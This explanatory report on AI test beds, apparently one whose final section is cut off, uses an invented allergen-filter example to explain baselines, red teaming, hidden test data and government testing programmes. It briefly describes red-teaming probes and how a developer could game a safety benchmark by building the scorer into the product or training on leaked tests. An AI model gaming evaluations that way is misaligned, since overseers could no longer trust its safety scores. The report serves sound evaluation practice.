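# Test beds for evaluating AI models: how they are designed, and how to tell whether a mitigation works

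## What a test bed is, and why finding a failure does not show that a fix works

A test bed is a controlled setting in which people run an AI system on tasks they choose, record what it does and score the results. Governments, AI companies and research groups build test beds mostly to find out how AI systems fail. A developer who learns of a failure usually changes something and then wants to say that the change fixed the problem. The record of the failure is poor evidence for that, even if the original test was careful.

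Suppose a company offers a meal-planning assistant. Users list their food allergies, ask for recipes in ordinary language and get a week of dinners back. The assistant must never suggest a dish that contains an allergen the user has declared. One day it suggests chicken satay, which comes with a peanut sauce, to a user who has declared a peanut allergy. The company responds by adding a filter, a small program that checks each recipe before the user sees it and blocks it if any ingredient matches the user's list. This example is used again later, and all its figures are invented.

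### The terms

The *model* is the trained network that writes the recipes. The *system* is the model together with its instructions, its filters, the tools it can call on and the people who use it. The company's filter changes the system but not the model. A tester who examines only the model can also miss the fault, because the model might handle peanuts well whenever it receives the allergy list, while the app around it drops the list after the third request. According to a summary of a workshop on AI testing by CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, most red-teaming exercises look at a single model in isolation, although many of the harms that worry policymakers arise when models interact with other services.

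*Red teaming* means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a system fail. The name comes from war games, in which a red team played the enemy, and it reached AI through cybersecurity. A red teamer working on the meal planner might declare a sesame allergy and then ask for a traditional hummus, which contains sesame. Red teaming is one of several ways to use a test bed. Another is to give the system a sample of ordinary requests and count the failures.

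A *mitigation* is any change meant to lower the chance or the harm of a failure, whether or not it works. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", a standard definition in risk analysis. Taken literally, this means we couldn't call the allergen filter a mitigation until somebody had shown that it works. The looser definition is more useful here because the question is whether the filter works.

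A *safeguard* is a mitigation, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon, that is meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a system. The allergen filter is a mitigation but not a safeguard, because the user with the peanut allergy wants it to work. A *baseline* is the same system measured under the same conditions without the mitigation, such as the meal planner with the filter switched off.

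### Four claims about one filter

After the satay incident the company might want to make any of four claims:

1. The assistant can suggest a declared allergen.
2. It does so at a certain rate, say in 4 of every 100 requests from users with allergies.
3. The filter lowers that rate in the test bed.
4. The filter lowers the harm that people come to when they use the assistant.

Each is harder to establish than the one before it. The satay case proves only that the failure can happen.

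A single record is enough to show that a failure can happen, provided someone else can check it. The record should state which version of the system ran, what the user had declared and asked for, and what the system returned, and someone should confirm that the dish contains peanuts. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that none exist, because testers who find nothing in a month of red teaming may have looked in the wrong places. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, and its results show only what happened under particular conditions.

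The satay case doesn't give a failure rate, because the red teamer who found it may have tried three requests or three thousand. The red teamer also probably picked each request because it looked likely to cause trouble. To report a rate such as 4%, the company needs a set of requests that represents some real population of requests, a rule for drawing from it, and a scoring rule that it applies to every answer, including the hundreds of harmless ones.

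Even then, the overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of breakfast requests and 10% of requests for South-East Asian dinners. A test with nine breakfasts for every such dinner gives an overall rate of 2.8%, while a test with equal numbers of each gives 6%. Both figures are correct for the same system, so anyone who quotes one has to say which mix it describes.

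The claim that the filter lowers the failure rate is causal. The filter's effect is the difference between how often the system fails with the filter and how often the same system would have failed on the same requests without it. A run with the filter on does not show what would have happened with it off, so testers have to estimate that from a baseline. CSET suggests that when a red-teaming exercise aims to test a model's defences, testers should perhaps always attack an unguarded version as well, so that they can compare the two.

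If a company switches the filter on, enters the satay request again and gets a safe dinner, that does not prove the filter works. A model of this kind usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different recipes on different runs. If the assistant fails on the satay request one time in five, a single rerun will come out safe four times in five with no filter at all.

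The mistake gets worse with more cases. Suppose the company runs 1,000 requests, each with a 4% chance of failure, and 40 fail. It then reruns those 40 with the filter on. Even if the filter does nothing, the expected number of failures in the rerun is 1.6, so the company could report that failures fell from 40 to one or two. Real requests are less uniform than this, and some would fail every time, which would make the spurious drop smaller. The filter would still look better than it is, because the company reran only the requests that had failed and not the 960 that had passed, some of which could fail on a second run.

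A clean rerun can also have causes other than chance. The model's supplier may have released an update in the same week. Or the engineer who wrote the filter, working from the satay complaint, may have added the word "satay" to a list. That filter would catch the reported case but miss gado-gado, an Indonesian salad with a similar peanut sauce.

Sometimes the filter's log gives the company better evidence than a rerun alone. If the log contains a satay recipe that the model wrote and the filter blocked, the filter stopped a failure on that occasion. Like the original complaint, this is evidence from a single case. It proves that the filter can work, but not how often it works or how much it lowers the overall failure rate.

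The claim about harm depends on what happens outside the test bed. Real users leave allergies off their lists, misspell them, or cook for guests whose allergies nobody has entered. They also react to the filter. Suppose the filter halves the rate of bad suggestions from 4% to 2%, and the test properly demonstrated this. Before the filter, 80% of users with allergies read through the ingredients themselves and caught any problem. Once the app advertises allergen protection, only 50% do. The share of requests in which an allergen gets past both the system and the user then rises from 0.8% (4% × 20%) to 1% (2% × 50%), even though the filter works as well as it did in the test.

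The figures are chosen to make the point, and in practice a filter that halves the failure rate may well do good. Evidence of whether it does has to come from users, through complaints, records of what happened after release, and trials in which ordinary people plan ordinary meals. CSET recommends supplementing red teaming with controlled releases to small groups, similar to software beta tests, because these give feedback on how people actually behave. Such evidence is slow to gather because serious allergic reactions are rare, and the company may never hear of the ones its recipes cause.

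### How policy documents run the two tasks together

Much writing on AI policy treats testing a system and making it safer as the same activity. For example, Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed frameworks dated 2023 to 2025, including guidance from the US standards institute NIST, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California bill. They sorted nearly all of the mitigations into 23 subcategories. The largest was "Testing & Auditing", with 127 entries, or 15% of the total, from 12 of the 13 documents. Risk management was second with 125. The whole category of technical and security measures, which includes model alignment, protection against model theft and output filters, had 101.

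The most common kind of mitigation in these documents does not, by itself, change the system. For example, running the meal planner on a thousand requests leaves the planner unchanged.

The classification can fairly be defended, because tests guide decisions. A company that had planned to launch on Monday may see a 4% failure rate and hold off, in which case fewer people eat peanuts. A critic could therefore fairly object if I called the test irrelevant to safety.

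But in that case the decision to hold back, rather than the test, reduces the risk. Saeri and colleagues included an entry only if it met their definition of an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. A test meets that definition only if we assume that somebody will act on the result and that the action will work.

Their description of the subcategory has the same ambiguity. It covers evaluations that "identify risks" and evaluations that "verify safety", as if the same exercise could do both. A red team that finds the satay recipe has identified a risk, but verifying that the filter removed it requires a different test, with a baseline. CSET concludes that "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it", and describes how people confuse the two in speech. When a developer promises to red-team a model for safety, the developer means that testers will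 try to measure how safe it is, but listeners take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

The count of 127 should not carry too much weight. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a mitigation appears need not reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it, and they did not search the literature systematically. They also state that they did not evaluate whether any of the mitigations is effective. More relevantly, they found that many mitigations come with no statement of which risk they address. Nobody can begin to test whether such a mitigation reduces a failure, because no failure has been named.

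### What makers of medical devices have to show

Other industries have long treated finding a fault and checking that a fix works as separate tasks. In the United States, a medical device company that finds a fault in its products must deal with the cause and then check that the fix worked.

The legal basis for this duty changed recently. The *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, requires manufacturers to document a quality system that complies with the applicable requirements of ISO 13485, an international standard for medical devices. *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice that introduced the rule, states in reply to a commenter that all sections of the standard apply to device manufacturers. The standard's text has had the force of law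 since 2 February 2026, according to the FDA's instructions to its inspectors. A device is legally adulterated if its maker fails to comply.

Clause 8.5.2 of the standard requires a manufacturer to have a documented procedure for corrective action (ISO, 2016). The procedure must cover determining the cause of a fault, planning and carrying out the action, verifying that the action does not harm the device's safety or performance, and reviewing whether the action was effective. When inspectors return to a company with earlier findings against it, the FDA has them consider, among other things, how deeply the company investigated the cause and "verification and/or validation of effectiveness of corrective action(s)".

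Tartal's *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, an FDA training talk on the version that the 2026 rule replaced, explains the same idea with a misspelled word on a slide. Fixing the word is a correction. Adding a spell-check to slide preparation is a corrective action, because it addresses the cause. But a spell-check can also change words that were right, so the presenter has to check for new errors as well as old ones. Tartal also recalls being suspicious, as an auditor, of companies that prescribed more staff training for fault after fault. They could document both the failure and the remedy, but the problem remained.

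The comparison is limited because Clause 8.5.2 calls for a review of effectiveness but doesn't specify a method or mention a baseline. A device fault is also a departure from a written requirement, whereas developers of AI systems often have no agreed figure for how many bad answers are too many. But in both cases, developers need to check whether the remedy worked and whether it broke anything else. A filter that blocked every recipe would reduce the meal planner's failure rate to zero but leave users with no recipes. A filter that searched for the letters "nut" would needlessly block nutmeg, doughnuts and butternut squash for the user with the peanut allergy, and would still allow the satay if the recipe listed only "satay sauce".

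## The kinds of test bed and who runs them

The meal-planning company has no evidence yet that its filter works, and to get some it has to run the planner in a test bed. Some test beds hide the test cases from the developer, while others let a tester switch a defence on and off. Government centres test models before release, and a few regulators supervise trials with ordinary users. Hardly any test bed offers all of this, so the company should decide which of the four claims it wants to support before it picks a test bed.

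### Hidden data on a government server

When developers can see a test, its questions may end up in their training data, by accident or on purpose. A model can then score well because it has memorised the answers. A sequestered-data server prevents this by keeping the test data away from developers. They submit a model, and the server's operator runs it on the hidden data and returns a score.

NIST launched a server of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) offers two ways to take part. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and they learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. Taking part is voluntary, and anyone who accepts the rules may apply.

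In the three opening tasks, models that handle both pictures and text analyze images. NIST lists the tasks' fields as quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the public safety task uses video of events. None of the tasks concerns harmful answers or compares a system with and without a mitigation.

AITE is still small. It started with those three tests and results from a single model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST accepts a very limited number of new tests and models, mainly to practise working with outsiders. In the second, it plans to take a few more, chosen to widen the range of tasks. It then plans to scale up to large numbers, and finally to grow continuously as needs change. The phases have no dates because their timing depends on capacity and participation.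 NIST eventually hopes to run hundreds of tasks, and it promises a public leaderboard that shows each score with its uncertainty.

A server like this can measure a rate well, but only for the cases it holds. On the programme's question-and-answer page, NIST warns readers not to expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, so a model's score on video events doesn't show how well it handles peanuts. NIST thinks some generalisation might become possible, in some circumstances, once AITE has many datasets.

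The meal-planning company would therefore need a new task. If it supplied its own collection of allergy requests, the people who built the filter would have access to the test data, so a good score would be weak evidence that the filter works. It would be better for an allergy charity to supply the requests and for the company to submit the planner both with and without the filter. NIST accepts any model that works with its interface and meets the evaluation rules, so a planner with a filter attached might qualify. But in the early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to integrate and how much impact it expects from them, so the meal-planning task may have to wait.

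### Software for attacking and defending a system

A company that doesn't want to wait can download software and build its own test bed. It needs a copy of its system and a defence it can switch off.

Much of this software grew out of research on image recognition. Researchers had found that small, deliberate changes to a picture, such as a few stickers on a road sign, could make a model misidentify it. An *attack* is a procedure for making such changes. A *defence* is a mitigation against them, such as smoothing the picture before the model processes it or training the model on altered pictures. Testers measure a defence's effect by running the model on clean and altered pictures, both with and without the defence.

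In an invented example, an undefended model reads 95% of clean signs correctly but only 20% of signs altered by an attacker. With the defence on, it reads 90% of clean signs and 60% of altered ones. The defence raises accuracy on altered signs by 40 percentage points but lowers it on clean signs by 5, a drop that a tester would miss by running only the altered signs.

On 26 July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, a free and open-source platform that it says can measure how certain types of attack degrade a system's performance. Several users can work on one installation and share and reuse components, according to the catalogue record for NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*. This helps with checking a mitigation because a second team can reuse the first team's model and defence and test them with its own attack.

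DARPA, the US military's research agency, took the idea further in Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme it announced in 2019 that has since ended. Some teams built defences while others worked on ways to evaluate them. The evaluators' open-source software, Armory, packages the model, data, attack and defence so that others can run the same evaluation on different machines. Of the test beds described here, Armory comes closest to a purpose-built tool for measuring mitigations, although its ready-made scenarios mostly cover images, video and sound rather than assistants that write text.

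For a text assistant, the obvious choice is Inspect, which UK AISI released as open-source software in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of requests, a "solver" that produces the answers, and a scorer that marks them. The meal-planning company could put the planner in the solver and run the test twice, once with the filter off and once with it on. Since only the filter would change, it would explain any difference in scores too large to be due to chance.

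Companies also offer tools for evaluating models. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a suite it developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Nvidia, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the suite takes developers "from identifying weaknesses to measuring the effects of mitigations". It combines tests with further training meant to remove the weaknesses they find. A developer who trains and tests a model on the same cases will get an inflated score, so anyone using the suite needs to keep some cases out of training. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also uses the suite's list of risks in its public safety index. The index tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so it can show when a safeguard blocks too much.

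All these tools can support the claim that a mitigation lowers the failure rate in the test bed, but only for the attacks and requests the tester chose. A company testing its own filter has a strong incentive to choose easy ones, and none of the tools prevents this.

### Government testing behind closed doors

Some failures are too dangerous to test for in public. If a model can break into a hospital's network, a public test could help people who want to do the same. Governments therefore test the most capable models privately, often before release.

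In the United States this work falls to CAISI, a centre within NIST that became CAISSI in autumn 2026. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and after release.

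Developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's stated reason is to evaluate capabilities and risks thoroughly, but such a model is also half of what a test of a safeguard needs. Suppose a guarded model gives a useful answer to 3 of 100 dangerous requests. The safeguard may be working well, or the model may simply know very little about the subject. If the same model gives 70 useful answers with the safeguard off, the testers can credit the safeguard with most of the difference. If it gives 4, the safeguard has done almost nothing, at least on those requests. (These figures are invented too.)

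CAISI tests safeguards as well as capabilities. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions the centre's experience running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. It is harder for an outsider to establish whether CAISI routinely runs the same tasks on models with and without their safeguards.

UK AISI does similar work in Britain. Its annual budget is about eight times that of CAISSI, according to AP's November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

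A separate American scheme tests models' hacking abilities. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring these abilities, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The three agencies also had to set the level of ability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. They met the deadline, according to a White House official cited in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

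Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had still not published the framework more than a month after it was completed. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

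Measuring how well a model can hack is evidence of what the model can do, but not that any safeguard works. A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would bring mitigations into the review process. Introduced on 10 November 2026, it would make reviews compulsory and put the NSA in charge of them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could generally release a model only after implementing the NSA's recommendations. On that description, the developer would have to make the recommended changes but not show that they worked. The bill also provides for another review when a developer substantially modifies a model, which might catch a failed fix if the fix counted as a substantial modification.

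Private evaluators also test unreleased models, at the invitation of the companies that make them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with possible conflicts of interest, and AP reports that the large companies can limit evaluators' access or do without them. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. That is the right order for checking a mitigation. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. The same difficulty applies when a model is retested after a fix.

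### Who controls the American testing centre

The US government has wanted test beds since at least October 2023, when President Biden ordered NIST to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to make sure that testing environments for AI were available. NIST's response included Dioptra and ARIA, a pilot programme that looks at how AI affects the people who use it. Also that October, senators introduced the TEST AI Act, which would have had NIST and the Department of Energy develop test beds together. The bill had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month. AITE opened a year and a half later.

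CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 its parent, the Commerce Department, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its many duties included leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as the White House told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, so an administration can change them without asking Congress.

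The centre is also small. AP puts its allocation at $10 million a year, while CNN reported in August that it had less than $15 million and about 30 staff. The White House removed one director within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director.

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements. The centre continued testing internally. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November AP still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

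The halt doesn't cover everything. In October CAISSI helped write guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. Later that month the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI. In late November CAISSI asked for public comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. But the public can no longer see CAISSI's findings about particular models, which an outsider would need to check whether a safeguard works.

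There is also a dispute about whom the centre answers to. AP reported on 8 November 2026, citing two unnamed former government officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was a response to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

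Critics told AP that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither side can point to an altered finding, and outsiders would struggle to discover one because the reports are unpublished. For now, a developer may learn a good deal from a CAISSI evaluation, but customers can't tell whether a model's safeguards work just from hearing that the government tested it.

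### Supervised trials with real users

Whether a mitigation lowers harm depends partly on how users react to it. To see how they react, testers have to let people use the system while others watch and can step in.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for this through *regulatory sandboxes*. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a product for a limited time, sometimes in real conditions, under a plan agreed with a regulator. The Act originally gave every member state until August 2026 to set up a national sandbox or join one with other states. A company that follows its plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines for breaking the Act, but must still pay for any damage it causes. At the end, the regulator writes a report on what the company did and learned.

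The EU also helps pay for testing and experimentation facilities for AI in health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. These are real or realistic sites, such as hospitals and farms, where a company can test a product that is nearly ready for sale. Testers can see how a system performs in bad lighting or with hurried staff, conditions that a dataset may leave out.

The United Kingdom's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock, which it launched in 2024 and has since extended beyond the pilot. Companies with a new product work with the regulator and health service experts on a question that existing rules don't settle, such as how to watch for a decline in a system's performance once hospitals are using it. The main result is a better idea of what evidence regulators should ask for.

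That purpose limits what people can learn about mitigations from these schemes. The AI Act does not require a sandbox trial to include a baseline, and a regulator can learn a lot about a product without one. A company that wants to know how its filter affects users has to add a baseline to the trial plan.

Suppose the meal-planning company recruits 500 people with allergies, gives the filter to half of them, and has each person make 10 requests a week for 12 weeks, which gives 30,000 requests in each group. A dietitian checks every plan after the user approves it and before anyone shops, so nobody eats a dish that the dietitian recognises as dangerous. In the earlier example, allergens got past both the planner and the user in 0.8% of requests without the filter and 1% with it. At those rates, the dietitian would catch about 240 dangerous dishes in the group without the filter and 300 in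 the group with it. The company would have reason to suspect that the filter was making matters worse, which it could not have learned from tests on stored requests.

The trial still couldn't measure allergic reactions, because the dietitian is there to prevent them. Even without the dietitian, there would be few to count. If 1 in 1,000 of those dishes put somebody in hospital, we would expect fewer than one admission in each group. The trial therefore counts dangerous dishes as a substitute for harm. Another weakness is that people who know a dietitian is checking may read ingredients less carefully than they would at home.

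### Choosing between them

The meal planner company should start with software such as Inspect, because it can run the tests in-house with the filter on and off. If the filter makes no difference there, a more expensive test is unlikely to show that it works. If the filter does well, the company should ask someone else to write a new set of requests and keep them private, since its own staff know what the filter looks for. A trial with users is worthwhile only after that. Closed government testing is meant for dangers such as hacking and weapons, and is of little use for a meal planner.

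A developer whose model might help someone break into computer networks cannot run a trial in which real criminals attempt real crimes, so evidence about harm has to come from incidents after release. Before release, the best available test is a closed one in which outsiders attack the model both with and without its safeguards.

The table sets the kinds of test bed against the four claims.

| Kind of test bed | Access it needs | The system can fail | How often it fails | The mitigation lowers the rate in the test bed | The mitigation lowers harm in use |
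|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-data server (NIST's AITE) | A submitted model and data its developer has not seen | Yes | Yes, for that dataset | Only if the developer submits versions with and without the mitigation | No |
| Attack-and-defence software (Dioptra, Armory, Inspect), run by anyone | A copy of the system and a defence the tester can switch off | Yes | Yes, for the chosen requests or attacks | Yes, for the same requests or attacks | No |
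| Closed government testing (CAISSI, UK AISI) | An unreleased model, ideally with and without safeguards | Yes | Yes, on the agency's tasks | Yes, if testers run both versions; outsiders need published results | No |
| Supervised trial (EU sandboxes, AI Airlock), run by companies with regulators | Real users and somebody able to step in | Yes, for common failures | Yes, among the people in the trial | Yes, if some users go without the mitigation | Partly; small trials miss rare harms |

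## Designing the test: the claim, the tasks, the hidden data and the scoring

The meal-planning company can now run its planner in Inspect with the filter on and off. It still has to decide which requests to send, how to score the answers and what result would justify releasing the filter. A mistake in any of these decisions can produce a clear result about something other than whether the filter works.

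### The decision and the threat model

The company should start with the decision the test will inform, which is whether to release the filter next month. Its managers might agree to release it if it at least halves the rate of suggestions containing a declared allergen and blocks no more than 1 in 100 safe recipes. They should write down these conditions before anyone runs the test, because afterwards it is easy to find some measure on which the filter did well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes agreeing the approach in advance as best practice in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

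Under NIST's TEVV-Athlon, a method published as a draft in August 2026, an organisation also starts with its objectives and builds its own evaluation around them, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A consultant writing in Corporate Compliance Insights thought that starting with objectives might prevent a familiar problem, in which organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment but don't show that they assessed the right risk.

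The decision also determines whether the test needs a baseline. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic, in a paper of 13 November 2026, separated observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which examine whether a particular change altered that behaviour. The company needs a causal test.

The next part of the design is the *threat model*, a statement of who or what causes the harm, and with what access, skill and effort. For the meal planner, the harm comes from ordinary users who mistype an allergy or mention it only in passing, and from an app that drops the allergy list, rather than from attackers. The test therefore needs ordinary, rather careless requests. For a safeguard against weapons advice, the threat might be a chemistry graduate who spends a week rewording questions. The developer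 would learn almost nothing about whether the safeguard stops that person by testing it with polite one-line requests.

### Defining what to measure

"Allergen safety" is too vague to score. Evaluators call the quality they want to measure the *construct*, and the International Network advises them to define it precisely, state what it leaves out and measure its parts separately. The company might decide that a plan fails if any dish contains an allergen on the user's list, including one inside a bought ingredient such as satay sauce. It might leave out traces of nuts from a shared kitchen. It should count wrongly blocked recipes separately, because a single combined score could hide the fact that a filter prevents a few bad suggestions by blocking many good ones.

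NIST gives similar advice in AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and an automated one needs no person to mark each answer. NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network still linked to that draft, not a final version.

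Under the draft practices summarised in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should record what they will use the measurements for, and whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or serves as a proxy for it. Automated benchmarks work best on structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and less well on tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. For example, a program can compare a recipe with an allergy list, but it can't easily tell whether a parent would take the meal planner's advice as permission to skip reading the label.

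Automation can also make a test measure the wrong thing. The International Network warns that the decision to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily. For instance, it is easy to count recipes that contain the word "peanut", but the count would miss a recipe that lists only satay sauce, which usually contains peanuts.

### Harmless stand-ins: NIST's ARIA pilot

Some qualities are too dangerous or too private to test directly. For example, NIST will not use real personal data to test whether a chatbot leaks it, so it used harmless stand-ins in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI).

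Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot's report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST tested them in three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series knowledgeably without revealing anything that happens after a given episode. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues chose this task in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) to represent easier access to dangerous information, such as information about biological materials. In Meal Planner, the application had to suggest meals that suited people's diets and allergies. This is almost exactly the invented company's product, but NIST used the task to represent systems that serve some groups of people worse than others. Pathfinder, a travel-planning task, represented confident false statements.

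The plan required three levels of testing for every application. In *model testing*, NIST sent a fixed set of prompts to check that the application did what its developer claimed. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In the *field test*, people used it for ordinary purposes, then filled in a questionnaire. Schwartz and colleagues hoped that following one task through all three levels would let them relate what an application can do to what goes wrong under attack and what happens to ordinary users.

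NIST (2025) lists only a few fixed prompts: three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. All eight meal prompts concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a $50 budget and a nut allergy. Hamburgers rarely contain nuts, so a planner that ignored the allergy would probably pass that prompt. Prompts like this would also be a poor test of the company's filter, because the planner would probably pass most of them with the filter off, leaving few failures for the filter to prevent.

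Red teamers had more freedom. In the meal scenario, they had to get the application to include a prohibited ingredient or withhold food advice the user had asked for. They reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort this took, so that NIST could tell a success at the first attempt from one at the fiftieth. Field testers planned meals around their own diets or preferences, then reported whether the advice conflicted with these and how likely they were to cook the meal.

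Schwartz and colleagues expected ARIA to provide insights into how well guardrails and mitigations work, but the pilot's rules made this difficult. Under their plan, each team could submit only one application per scenario. A developer could not enter the same planner both with and without a filter, so the pilot lacked the kind of baseline the company needs. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation.

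### What television spoilers can show about dangerous information

NIST argues that testers can replace sensitive content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, with spoilers about *Friends* and still reproduce the behaviour of somebody trying to get at it. In both cases the system should share some information and withhold the rest, while the user asks for the withheld part directly and then in roundabout ways.

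The spoiler test can show whether a system keeps to a boundary set at the start of a conversation, which kinds of indirect question get past that boundary, and how much permitted information the system withholds. Testers can use untrained volunteers and publish every transcript, which they couldn't do in a test about nerve agents.

But the spoiler task has a much simpler boundary. An episode comes either before the cut-off or after it, so the model doesn't have to weigh a question's benefits against its dangers. In chemistry, the same procedure can have good and bad uses. DualChem, Scale's chemistry benchmark, has 600 questions with this kind of ambiguity, and Scale has run about 30 models on it. FedScoop reports that models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use.

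The consequences of a leak also differ, because one sentence can spoil a series, while a would-be poisoner needs many correct steps, which the model may not know. A system that leaks spoilers might be harmless on chemistry because it knows very little chemistry, or because its developer added filters for weapons questions and none for television. A system might also withhold spoilers but reveal dangerous chemistry to an experienced chemist with months to keep trying.

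The usefulness of a stand-in test depends on how the mitigation works. A filter that looks for the names of pathogens would block no spoilers, so the spoiler test would show no effect however well the filter worked on dangerous questions. If a developer trained the model to respect any boundary in its instructions, the spoiler test would be a reasonable first check, but somebody would still have to show that improvement on spoilers goes with improvement on dangerous questions. A government centre could do this by running both tests on a dozen systems, before and after the same change, and keeping the dangerous test confidential.

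### Keeping the test data hidden

The company has to keep some of its requests away from the engineers who build the filter and from whoever trains the model. NIST withholds AITE's data so that nobody can train a model on it. Scale also withheld DualChem's data. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that this was because models learn tests that are widely distributed.

The International Network recommends dividing the data into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five items to explore, 70–80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final measurement, and they don't look at the final set until then. The Network says that reporting results on data already used for adjustments is among the most common and consequential mistakes. The company can divide the requests for testing its filter in the same way. Its engineers may study the tuning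 requests freely but must not see the final ones.

These proportions are a rule of thumb, and they would make the company's final test too small. If it kept 250 of 1,000 requests for that test, at a failure rate of 4% it would expect 10 failures without the filter, and 5 if the filter halved the rate. Chance could easily produce that difference. The company should hold back many more requests, and the Network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share.

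Evaluators who publish their questions can make leaks easier to detect by adding a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, to the test files. NIST's draft recommends this, according to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026). If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included those files. The check fails if somebody copies the questions without the string.

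The program that scores the answers needs protection too. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, point out that a developer with access to this program could build it into the product and discard every answer it marks as unsafe. The product would then get a perfect safety score even if it still gave dangerous answers that the program missed.

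Outsiders can't check hidden requests for mistakes. The company could publish its scoring rule and a few sample requests, and ask an allergy charity to inspect the rest.

### Scoring the answers

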